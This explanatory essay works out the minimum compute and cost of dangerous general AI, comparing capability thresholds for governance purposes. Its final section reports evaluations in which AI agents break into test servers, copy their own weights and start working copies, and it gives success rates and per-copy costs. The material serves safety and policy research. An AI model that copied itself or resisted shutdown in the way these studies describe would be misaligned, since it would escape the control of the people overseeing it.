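# Which capability threshold to use when estimating the minimum cost of dangerous general AI

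## What a minimum cost estimate measures

A minimum cost estimate for dangerous AI is an estimate of the least computing power or money needed to build or run an AI system capable of a stated kind of serious harm. It matters most for judging whether governments could hold back AI development if they decided to, because restraint is much easier to enforce if a dangerous system needs a large, monitored data centre than if it needs one gaming computer.

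*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while AI chips are physical objects that come from a very concentrated supply chain. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of these chips in one data centre and a great deal of power.

The advantage shrinks as the number of chips falls. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and considered which data centres its inspectors could find. They judge that data centres with 100,000 AI chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and they think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Barnett (2026) writes in *The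 Closing Window* that if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through chips would probably stop being feasible. Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

This logic does not apply to a few narrow systems. Sastry and colleagues note that specialised military AI could pose major risks with little computing power. The open question is about general systems.

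### Training, modifying and running a model

Developers train a model by feeding it a very large body of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs improve. The longest stage, pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model with smaller rounds of training on more specific data. Anyone who has the trained parameters can run the model, which is called inference. Training compute is the total computing power used to create a model, and inference compute is the computing power used to run one.

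Training a model costs far more than running a single copy. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) for training, but only a few to run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, cites figures for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020: about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train it, and about 3 × 10^11 for a single inference, which yields roughly one word. Training therefore took about as much computation as a trillion inferences. A company with hundreds of millions of users can still spend more on inference than on training, but someone who wants only one dangerous copy would not have that expense.

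Modifying a model also takes little compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much as the original training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, by the figure that Scher and colleagues use, so 1% would be 4 × 10^22. Someone who starts from a downloaded model needs compute only to modify and run it. An estimate that covers only training from scratch can therefore overstate the minimum by a factor of a hundred or more.

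Running a model takes memory as well as speed. The parameters of the top open-weight models take up around one terabyte, according to Barnett. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1.28 terabytes and can hold such a model, though they would need years to train it.

The speed a system needs depends on how much work it has to do for each useful result. Boaz Barak (2022), in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, estimated this for a system that could stand in for a human worker. Producing words at the pace of human speech takes about 10,000 inferences an hour. Barak raised this to between 100,000 and a million to allow for reasoning that never appears in the output and for choosing the best of many attempts. For a model with ten trillion parameters, that meant $100 to $1,000 an hour at 2022 prices. Barak stressed that the estimate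 is very rough, but it shows that the cost of running a model varies by a factor of ten or more with the amount of reasoning the task requires.

### From operations to chips, days and dollars

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car travels and FLOP/s to its speed. A training run requires a certain number of FLOP, and more chips perform them in less time.

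Consider a run of 10^22 FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros) on 16 H100s. The conversion goes as follows.

1. An H100 can perform 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, a format known as FP16. On 8-bit numbers (FP8), which are less precise, it is twice as fast, at 1,980 trillion FLOP/s.
2. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 50% utilisation, an H100 working in FP8 delivers 990 trillion FLOP/s.
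3. Sixteen such chips deliver 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.58 × 10^16.
4. Dividing 10^22 by that speed gives about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
5. Sixteen chips for 7.3 days come to about 2,800 chip-hours.
6. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the rent is about $7,700.

The first four steps reproduce a calculation by Scher and colleagues, who describe FP8 and 50% utilisation as realistic but optimistic. In FP16 at the same utilisation, the run takes 14.6 days and costs twice as much as in FP8. In FP16 at 30% utilisation, it takes more than three weeks and costs about $26,000. These two settings are worth checking first when comparing published estimates, since they alone can account for a threefold difference.

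Larger runs scale in proportion:

| Training compute | Chip-hours | Time on 16 H100s | Rent at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 2,800 | 7.3 days | $7,700 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 28,000 | 73 days | $77,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 280,000 | 2 years | $770,000 |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 1.1 million | 8 years | $3.1 million |

In this idealised arithmetic, the rent in the last column does not depend on the number of chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs $770,000 whether it uses 16 chips for two years or 1,600 chips for a week. A limit on cluster size therefore slows a large run without raising its cost, while a limit on total FLOP applies no matter how long the developer waits.

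Dollar figures also need a date. The price of $2.74 an hour comes from an index of completed rentals on 16 October 2026. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares it with a median advertised price of $3.53, at which the week-long run costs $9,900. One-year contracts for the same chip rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that rates were falling again in late November 2026. The dollar cost of a run can rise by more than a third even if the chips and methods stay the same, which is a good reason to state the minimum in FLOP and convert it to dollars afterwards.

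A group that wants to avoid a cloud provider's records has to buy GPUs instead of renting them. In 2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, or about 65 times the rent for the week-long run. Neither price includes salaries, data or failed attempts.

### The current minimum and the ultimate minimum

The current minimum cost is the least anyone could spend today, with known methods, to obtain a system that meets a given threshold. The ultimate minimum cost is the least anyone could spend with any possible method, including methods nobody has discovered yet.

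The invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, lowered the current minimum. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the operations needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, so the current minimum was higher by roughly that factor before. The invention left the ultimate minimum unchanged because the transformer was always possible.

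The current minimum can also fall without a new discovery. If a company releases an open-weight model that already meets a threshold, the minimum training cost immediately drops to zero, and only the cost of running the model remains. "Known methods" is ambiguous too, because AI companies keep some of their techniques secret. A company may be able to reach a threshold for much less than an outsider who relies on published work, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

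Which minimum matters depends on how long a restriction has to last. A limit meant to hold for a year or two can be based on the current minimum, with a safety margin. If the restriction has to last for decades while research continues, the current minimum will keep falling towards the ultimate one, so the limit has to account for the ultimate minimum, however low that is. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. They also think that approaches other than deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading models, would probably need far less computing power, and they concede that their treaty would fail if one of these approaches succeeded.

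### What a working system proves

The best evidence about either minimum is a system that works. If somebody builds a system that meets a threshold with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, then the minimum for that threshold is no higher than 4 × 10^24 FLOP. In symbols:

ultimate minimum ≤ current minimum ≤ cost of the cheapest working system

The cost of a demonstration is therefore an upper bound on both quantities, and a later, cheaper demonstration lowers that bound. The bound does not show how far below it the true minimum lies.

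AI companies' training budgets are only limited evidence of the minimum cost. Companies spend huge sums on training and have good reason to avoid waste, so their budgets may be close to the current minimum. But they mostly try to get the best model they can for a given budget, and few have much reason to look for the smallest budget that reaches a given level of a dangerous ability.

An upper bound is also only as reliable as the figures behind it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, published figures for training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. There is no agreed standard for what to include. The European Union's AI Act uses a broader count, which includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The difference can be large when a small model learns from the outputs of a big one. The small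 model is cheap for someone who already has access to the big one, because the big model's cost has already been paid. But a government asking whether the small model could have existed without the big one should count the cost of both.

Failures are much weaker evidence than successes. Scher and colleagues observe that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have "so far appeared to be innocuous", and add that research could change this. Their observation covers only the models that developers happened to build at that scale, with the methods of the time. It makes it less likely that the current minimum for a catastrophic system is below 10^22 FLOP, but it is very weak evidence about the ultimate minimum, which could depend on methods nobody has thought of yet.

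A true lower bound needs an argument that nothing cheaper could work. Computer scientists have such arguments for some problems. Sorting 1,000 items by comparing pairs takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, because the items have 1,000! (1,000 × 999 × ... × 1) possible orders and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain. The proof covers every method that sorts by comparing pairs, including undiscovered ones. It works because the task has an exact definition and the only permitted step is a comparison. Dangerous abilities have no such definition, and nobody has a comparable proof for them.

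Published "lower bounds" for advanced AI are therefore mostly judgements. In the same 2022 post, Barak estimated that developers would have to scale up the language models of the day by a factor of "at least 10-100" to get a system that could replace many human workers. Barak based this on test scores, which suggested at least a tenfold increase over a model with half a trillion parameters, and on a comparison with the human brain that Barak called hand-wavy. Small changes in the factor make a large difference to cost, because a bigger model also needs more data, so training cost grows with roughly the square of model size. Barak put it at $50 billion for ten trillion parameters and $5 trillion for a hundred trillion. The calculation also assumed that developers would go on enlarging the same kind of model. Even if every number were right, it would be a lower bound for only that method, and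 Barak listed cheaper ways of training among the problems that researchers still had to solve.

Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they chose cautious limits.

### The candidate thresholds

Estimating any of these quantities requires specifying what the system must be able to do. "Artificial general intelligence" is too vague for this, since Barak found people using it for anything from a perfect score on an IQ test to superintelligence. Four narrower thresholds are the main candidates.

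Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to copy itself to new machines, obtain resources and keep running without human help. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of improving AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that catastrophic abilities could then improve faster than governments notice. Help to weapons developers is measured by uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than with the tools they already have. Broadly superhuman AI, also called superintelligence, outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

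## What makes a capability threshold dangerous

Each of the four candidate thresholds names an ability. Calling one of them dangerous also requires an account of how the ability leads to harm. Barnett gives a broad account, under which an AI system is "catastrophically dangerous" if any of these statements is true:

- It can cause catastrophic harm directly.
- It can substantially help to develop a system that causes such harm.
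- Someone could modify it so that it causes such harm.
- Someone could modify it so that it substantially helps to develop a system that does.

Barnett goes beyond direct harm because a government that permits any of these systems may lose the option of restraint later.

Barnett gives no figure for "catastrophic", but two state laws do. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act draw the line at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, includes a clause on systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That bar is much higher, since a system could easily do $1 billion of damage without being close to able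 to disempower humanity.

"Modify" also needs a limit, because with enough computing power someone could "modify" a network of random numbers into any model by training it. A usable definition has to limit the compute used for modification, for example to 1% of the original training compute, which fine-tuning typically stays under. The bill sets a looser limit by covering systems that someone "can easily" modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

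"Substantially help" is the hardest part to define, since chips, programming languages and textbooks all help people build AI. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system is capable enough to set off dangerous AI development by itself. The bill has the same problem. It also bans systems with any "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first trait on its list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. An opinion article against the bill, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points out that the sponsors credit today's models with automating research in their press release. A press release is not a test result, but if existing models do qualify, the current minimum cost is no higher than the price of the cheapest one, and that minimum can't be used to estimate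 what a more capable system would need.

### Direct harm and added risk

A definition limited to direct harm avoids the problem of deciding how much help is substantial. But nearly all of the harm that people fear from AI involves a person at some point. The definition covers models that help someone make a weapon only if it counts harm done by a person acting on a model's output. Barnett seems to count such harm, because biological weapons development is one of the uses that Barnett would want inspectors to look for if dangerous models existed.

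Other definitions start from what an AI system adds. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Everyone who might cause harm starts with some of what they need, such as money, training, materials or staff, and AI supplies some of the rest. The same model can therefore be dangerous in a state laboratory and useless to a novice, or the reverse if the state already knows everything the model can offer. Company policies often don't state who is using the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of a threshold for automating attacks that does not specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert.

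Anterola and colleagues put added risk into an equation. For each type of attack,

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The added harm is the figure with AI minus the figure without it, summed over all types of attack.

A model's danger depends on how much harm it adds in absolute terms. In an invented example, criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $10 million, for a total of $200 million. With a new model they make 2,000 attempts and 5% succeed, for a total of $1 billion, so the model adds $800 million a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. A 5% rise in deaths is far worse for heart attacks because they kill many more people.

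The equation works best for harms that have happened before. There is no record of a system escaping human control, so N and P are guesses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline to subtract, so all of the risk is added risk.

A threshold based on what a model can do and one based on the harm it adds can classify the same model differently. Anterola and colleagues compare the cyber thresholds of two companies. Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm at a severe scale, while OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's if few attackers would use it or if attackers already had something as good.

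An ability is the more convenient threshold for estimating minimum cost, because testers can check it without knowing how many criminals there are, but it is only a proxy for risk. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that whoever picks the level of ability also decides how much risk to accept, usually without writing that decision down.

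Some thresholds in company policies assume the company's own safeguards are in place, but someone who builds a system at home or downloads one can leave them out. Anterola and colleagues allow for this with a multiplier that is 1 for a model on a public online service and can be higher for an open-weight model. A minimum cost estimate should assume unrestricted access, since the person paying for the system controls it.

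### How the costs of different thresholds relate

Some facts about cost follow from logic alone. Write C(T) for the lowest cost of any system that meets threshold T.

Suppose that every system meeting threshold B also meets threshold A, so that B is stricter. The cheapest B system is then also an A system, and the cheapest A system cannot cost more than it does:

C(A) ≤ C(B)

Reaching a higher capability threshold never costs less than reaching a lower one. Raman and colleagues suggest that the precautionary threshold for open-weight models could be set halfway to human expert level, to leave a margin of safety. Reaching that threshold costs at most as much as reaching expert level, and may cost far less, so its cost is not an estimate of the cost of an expert-level system.

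The rule does not cover thresholds when neither contains the other. For example, a model could be good at weapons chemistry and very bad at copying itself, or the reverse. Logic alone does not determine which of these two capabilities is cheaper to achieve.

If meeting any one of several thresholds is enough to make a system dangerous, the cheapest sets the minimum:

C(A or B) = the smaller of C(A) and C(B)

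If meeting any one threshold on a list makes a system dangerous, adding another threshold can lower the minimum cost or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. An estimate that covers only superintelligence may therefore be much too high for someone who also worries about weapons. If a system must meet two thresholds to be dangerous, the minimum cost is at least the cost of meeting the more expensive one, and may be higher.

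Finally, suppose that the cheapest system meeting A can build one that meets B, for an extra cost k. Then

C(B) ≤ C(A) + k

Here k must include every cost after the first system exists: running it, its experiments and training the new system. The condition about the cheapest system also matters, because the cheapest automated researcher might be so slow or so bad at research that it needs an enormous k. A more expensive one could then produce the new system at a lower total cost. An A system that cannot build a B system at any price gives no bound.

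When B is stricter than A, the two results combine:

C(A) ≤ C(B) ≤ C(A) + k

The gap between the thresholds is then at most k. If k is small, a government's choice between them hardly affects the estimated cost.

The same reasoning limits how much Barnett's wider definition can lower the minimum cost. Let D be the threshold for direct harm, C(D) the lowest cost of a system that meets it, and m the budget for modification. A system that someone could turn into a D system for m or less must cost at least C(D) − m. Otherwise, buying and modifying it would produce a D system for less than C(D), which is impossible. Including modifiable systems therefore lowers the minimum by at most m. Including systems that help to build a D system lowers it by at most the cost of the remaining work. Barnett's definition gives a much lower figure than direct harm only when the step from the cheaper system to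 the harmful one is expensive.

These results hold without qualification for the ultimate minimum, but they hold for the current minimum only if someone knows that the route works. If nobody knows that an existing model could design a better one, C(B) by known methods stays high until someone tries it.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented.

| Threshold | Cheapest route without help from another AI system |
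|---|---|
| Helps novices make weapons | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Copies itself and survives | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Automates AI research | 10^25 FLOP |
| Broadly superhuman | 10^27 FLOP |

A government that worries only about broadly superhuman AI might look at the last row and conclude that 10^27 FLOP is the minimum. But suppose that the automated researcher can build a superhuman system for an extra 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is then

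10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 4 × 10^25 FLOP

which is 25 times less than 10^27. At the earlier rate of $7,700 per 10^22 FLOP, that is about $31 million instead of $770 million. If the extra work took 10^28 FLOP, the detour would be pointless and the minimum would stay at 10^27.

A government that counts all four abilities as dangerous gets a minimum of 2 × 10^24, from the weapons row. If it also counts models that someone could bring up to that level with 1% more compute, the minimum falls only to 1.98 × 10^24.

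Now suppose that a company releases the automated researcher as an open-weight model. No one else needs any compute to train it, so it replaces the weapons model as the entry that requires the least compute. The superhuman system now requires at most 3 × 10^25 FLOP, because only the extra work still needs compute.

### Hard cases

An ordinary computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without AI. NotPetya, which spread through company networks in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, ten times the figure in the state laws. Writing such a program takes negligible computing power, so a threshold that covered any self-copying software able to do $1 billion of damage would have a minimum cost close to zero. Barnett's definition excludes worms like this because it covers only AI systems. Such worms also usually stop spreading once people fix the flaws they depend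 on, whereas autonomous replication in Barnett's sense includes adapting to attempts at shutdown. Barnett adds that some AI systems with this ability might spread widely and still be far from capable of large-scale harm.

A superhuman chess engine can run on a phone, but it is not dangerous under any of the definitions. It is a useful test case for the modification clauses. Somebody could replace the engine's parameters and train the result on human text, but almost all of the cost would lie in the new training. A modification budget of 1% rules out that training, so the engine counts as harmless. If the definitions set no limit on modification, the engine would count as catastrophically dangerous, as would every other program.

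Whether a small protein-design model counts as dangerous depends on who has it. CSIS describes a related case from August 2026, in which researchers used genome-design models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised nearly 300 and recovered 16 working viruses. The project required experts, specially fine-tuned models and extensive laboratory work, so CSIS doubts that a novice could soon do anything comparable with harmful viruses, but thinks a well-equipped laboratory or a skilled insider might gain more. Under an added-risk definition, the model could therefore be dangerous in the laboratory's hands but not in the novice's. If it counts at all, it could set the minimum for the whole list, because a small specialised model may need far less compute than a general one.

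A system that answers questions brilliantly but has no internet access or tools can only return text. A definition that requires the system to cause harm by itself would exclude it. But a person can carry out its advice, and a short program can turn its answers into actions by repeatedly prompting the system for a command, running it and sending back the result. The system can't act because of how someone set it up, and changing that may cost almost nothing. If its answers are good enough to speed up AI research or get a weapons project past an obstacle, it meets Barnett's definition. A system that answers single questions brilliantly but loses track of a plan after twenty steps might not.

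A model that proves theorems but fails at long practical tasks is hard to classify. It could not manage a laboratory or run a cyberattack that takes days, but it might help to build a system that could. Suppose that mathematics makes up 10% of the working time in AI research. Doing that part instantly would speed up the research by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, which few people would call substantial. At 50%, the factor would be 2. This calculation assumes that the mix of work stays the same, and it can badly understate the value of a theorem that leads to a much cheaper training method. Whether the model counts as dangerous also depends on how expensive it would be to train it on longer tasks. If a small amount of fine-tuning is enough, its weakness at those tasks offers little protection.

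### What "general" adds

Barnett's definition does not require a system to be general. Adding the word is a restriction, and by the ordering rule a restriction can only raise the minimum or leave it unchanged:

C(dangerous) ≤ C(dangerous and general)

The minimum cost of dangerous general AI is therefore not the minimum for all dangerous software. The worm and the protein-design model may cost far less to build.

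It is still worth estimating the cost of general systems separately. A general system can deal with obstacles that its developers did not foresee, so defenders cannot stop it by closing one gap. People can also adapt it to a new purpose with little extra training, which makes k and m small for many harmful uses at once. A specialised model usually needs a person to supply the other skills. The difference also matters for enforcement, because Barnett's proposed regime would let developers keep training systems for narrow, safe purposes.

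Generality comes in degrees, and there is no agreed test for it. The bill's phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks" doesn't specify how many are enough. The ability can also be spread across several models. Raman and colleagues warn that testing models one at a time can understate the risk from models that work together. A modest language model that calls a chemistry model, a code-writing model and a planning program when needed may meet a threshold that none of them meets alone. The cost estimate then has to cover the whole collection, including any parts that are free to download.

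### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold describes the same performance every year, such as completing every step of an attack on a test network that the testers never update. The current minimum FLOP needed to reach such a threshold never rises.

A moving threshold depends on the state of the world. The level of ability required by OpenAI's wording about "reasonably hardened targets" rises as organisations get better at protecting their computers, even if the wording stays the same. AI can help them improve. CSIS reports that AI systems in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 fixes.

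In the invented example of the criminals, better protection might cut every success rate to a fifth of its previous level. Annual harm would fall from $1 billion to $200 million with the model, and from $200 million to $40 million without it. The model would then add $160 million of harm a year instead of $800 million. If the limit is $500 million, the model would no longer count as dangerous, although nobody has altered it.

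The compute needed to reach a moving threshold can rise or fall. Suppose that each year better methods divide the compute needed for any given ability by g, while better defences raise the ability needed to cause harm, which multiplies the compute needed by d. The minimum compute is then multiplied by d/g each year. If g = 3, it falls by a third when d = 2 and rises by a third when d = 4. Even if it has been rising, a lapse in the defences would bring it down again. CSIS notes that the US government has not finished an update, due in August 2025, to its rules for screening synthetic DNA orders.

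Defences also reduce the danger of crossing some thresholds much more than others. Patching software makes cyberattacks harder, and screening DNA orders makes biological weapons harder. Neither has much effect on whether a system can automate AI research inside a company that wants it to, so a fixed threshold is the natural choice for that ability.

Some thresholds move for the worse reason that the baseline for comparison has changed. If last year's model already enabled $900 million of harm, a new one that enables $1 billion adds only $100 million. Ten such steps would add $1 billion a year without any model exceeding a $500 million limit on added harm. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and finds that AI companies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some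 companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

If the baseline includes existing AI, the estimated minimum cost of a dangerous system can wrongly rise when a dangerous model is released. Suppose someone releases an open-weight model that gives real help to weapons makers. A second model of equal ability would add nothing to what is already available, so it would count as safe, and the estimated minimum would rise to the cost of training a more capable model. With a baseline that excludes modern AI, the minimum training cost correctly falls to zero, because weapons makers can use the released model without training another.

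## Autonomous replication as the threshold

Of the four candidate thresholds, autonomous replication has the most direct evidence about cost. Several research groups have had AI systems copy themselves to another machine, and they report which models and chips they used. But the groups tested different parts of the ability, and the lowest costs come from the easiest tests.

### The steps a system has to complete

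The usual definition comes from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it to the extent that it can do all of these things by itself:

- make money, for example through freelance work or crime
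- use money or other resources to obtain more computing power
- install its own parameters and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The definition does not require the system to escape from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted the threshold to apply to leaked or stolen models too. An open-weight model has nothing to escape from, so the definition suits an estimate of minimum cost.

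Autonomous replication can be divided into four steps. The system has to obtain money or computers, copy its parameters to a new machine, start the copy there, and survive attempts to remove it. The copy has to be able to do the same, or the process ends after one generation.

Replication does no harm by itself. Kinniment and colleagues worry that a system with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies could, for example, train better successors or commit simple crimes like blackmail on a huge scale. The UK government's AI Security Institute built *RepliBench* to test for this ability, and its announcement of the tests describes consequences ranging from a nuisance like a malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

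### Tests of the separate steps

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents (programs that let a language model take actions on a computer) from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. They tested the agents on 12 tasks that they considered easier than real replication. The agents finished only the easiest ones, and Kinniment and colleagues judged them far from the threshold. But they warned that further training or better supporting software could make a more capable agent out of the same model, so the result was not an upper limit.

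RepliBench followed in 2025. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining resources, installing the model on new machines and keeping it there. The institute tested seven leading models. On 15 of the 20 families, the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

Ten tries is a generous allowance. If the tries are independent, a system with only a 6.7% chance of success on each has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If the same system had to complete three such steps in a row, with one try at each, it would succeed about once in 3,300 attempts.

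The models were good at ordering cloud computers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a bank-style identity check and struggled to set up lasting copies from scratch. The institute expected better image generators to help with the identity check. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed identity checks for cloud computing among the steps that models could not reliably complete, although models have improved a lot since then.

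Even a perfect score on RepliBench would not put an upper bound on cost. The institute points out that a model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, add that replication tests often don't check whether a model can persist or pay for new computers. In their own benchmark, eight models completed 26 of 40 trials, but the most demanding form of persistence was a program that restarts on a schedule, and no model had to buy computing power.

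### Tests of the whole copying process

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 32 AI systems, built around different language models, could make complete working copies of themselves when asked. Each system had ten trials. The target was an isolated environment that behaved like a separate computer, and the instructions included the login details. The system had to plan the move, transfer its files, install missing software and start a copy that answered messages.

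Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, and the best did so in 70% of trials. Qwen2.5-14B, a 14.8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in three of its ten trials. The target machine had one A800, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but Pan and colleagues note that a model of this size can run on a mid-range personal computer.

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, made the test harder in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They withheld the login details, so the system had to break into a prepared test server before it could copy anything.

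Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, or 33%, on a single A100 (an older Nvidia data-centre chip). This excludes 11 runs in which the model refused to take part, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 27%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 33% figure is roughly 22% to 47%. The model took control of the server in 28 runs and copied its parameters in 27, but started a working copy in only 16.

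In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave the same model one instruction on a server in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, and successive copies went on to Finland and India, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, but it copied Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than itself because Anthropic does not release its models' parameters. Qwen succeeded in only 19% of attempts when it worked alone. Air and colleagues used Opus to estimate what open-weight models might achieve as they catch up. The 81% success rate is not evidence of what a copy of Opus would cost.

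Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) studied much cheaper hardware: household devices such as Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, but in simplified tests with some security steps removed (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

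A 27-billion-parameter model passed Palisade's test in May, but Anthropic found in October that models of that size were not quite ready. The results probably differed because the tasks were different. Palisade's targets were servers with powerful chips and standard software, which a TV box lacks.

### What the results imply about cost

Air and colleagues estimate that an A100 rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Qwen3.6-27B's successful attempts to copy itself took about 50 minutes on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. If failed attempts take as long and one in three attempts succeeds, each new copy requires an average of 2.5 A100-hours, or $2.50 to $5. Keeping one copy running costs $24 to $48 a day, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two H100s per copy, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour.

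Neither research group reports how much compute Alibaba used to train these models, but a common rule of thumb gives a rough figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. For each token, training uses each parameter in about two operations to make a prediction and about four to correct the model. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so only those active parameters count. In Alibaba's naming, "A10B" means 10 billion active parameters.

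Alibaba reported about 18 trillion training tokens for the Qwen2.5 family and 36 trillion for Qwen3. The estimates below assume 36 trillion for the later Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as well, which could easily be too low. The last column uses the earlier rate of $7,700 per 10^22 FLOP.

| Model copied | Success rate | Chips per copy | Training compute | Rent for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (Pan and colleagues) | 30% | one A800 | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.2 million |
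| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Air and colleagues) | 13% | one A100 | 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP | $500,000 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Air and colleagues) | 33% | one A100 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.5 million |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (Air and colleagues) | 19% | two H100s | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.7 million |

Of the models that copied themselves, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took the least compute to train. It has more parameters than Qwen3.6-27B and takes up more memory, but it needed only about a ninth of the training compute because just 3 billion of its parameters are active at a time. Its predecessor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has the same dimensions but failed all 25 of its attempts to copy itself. Something in the newer model's training accounts for its success, so compute alone does not predict which models can copy themselves.

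All four training figures are probably too low because, like most such figures, they cover only the main training run. But this doesn't matter to someone who wants a replicating system today, because all four models are free to download and they would pay only the $1 to $2 an hour.

### Weak targets and large files

The most obvious objection to Palisade's result, which Air and colleagues acknowledge, is that the targets were deliberately vulnerable. Each server had a single, easy flaw and no further defences, and exposed login details in a way that real servers rarely do. The instructions also named the target. On the open internet, a system would first have to find a machine it could reach, break into and run on. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, since few internet-facing servers have suitable chips.

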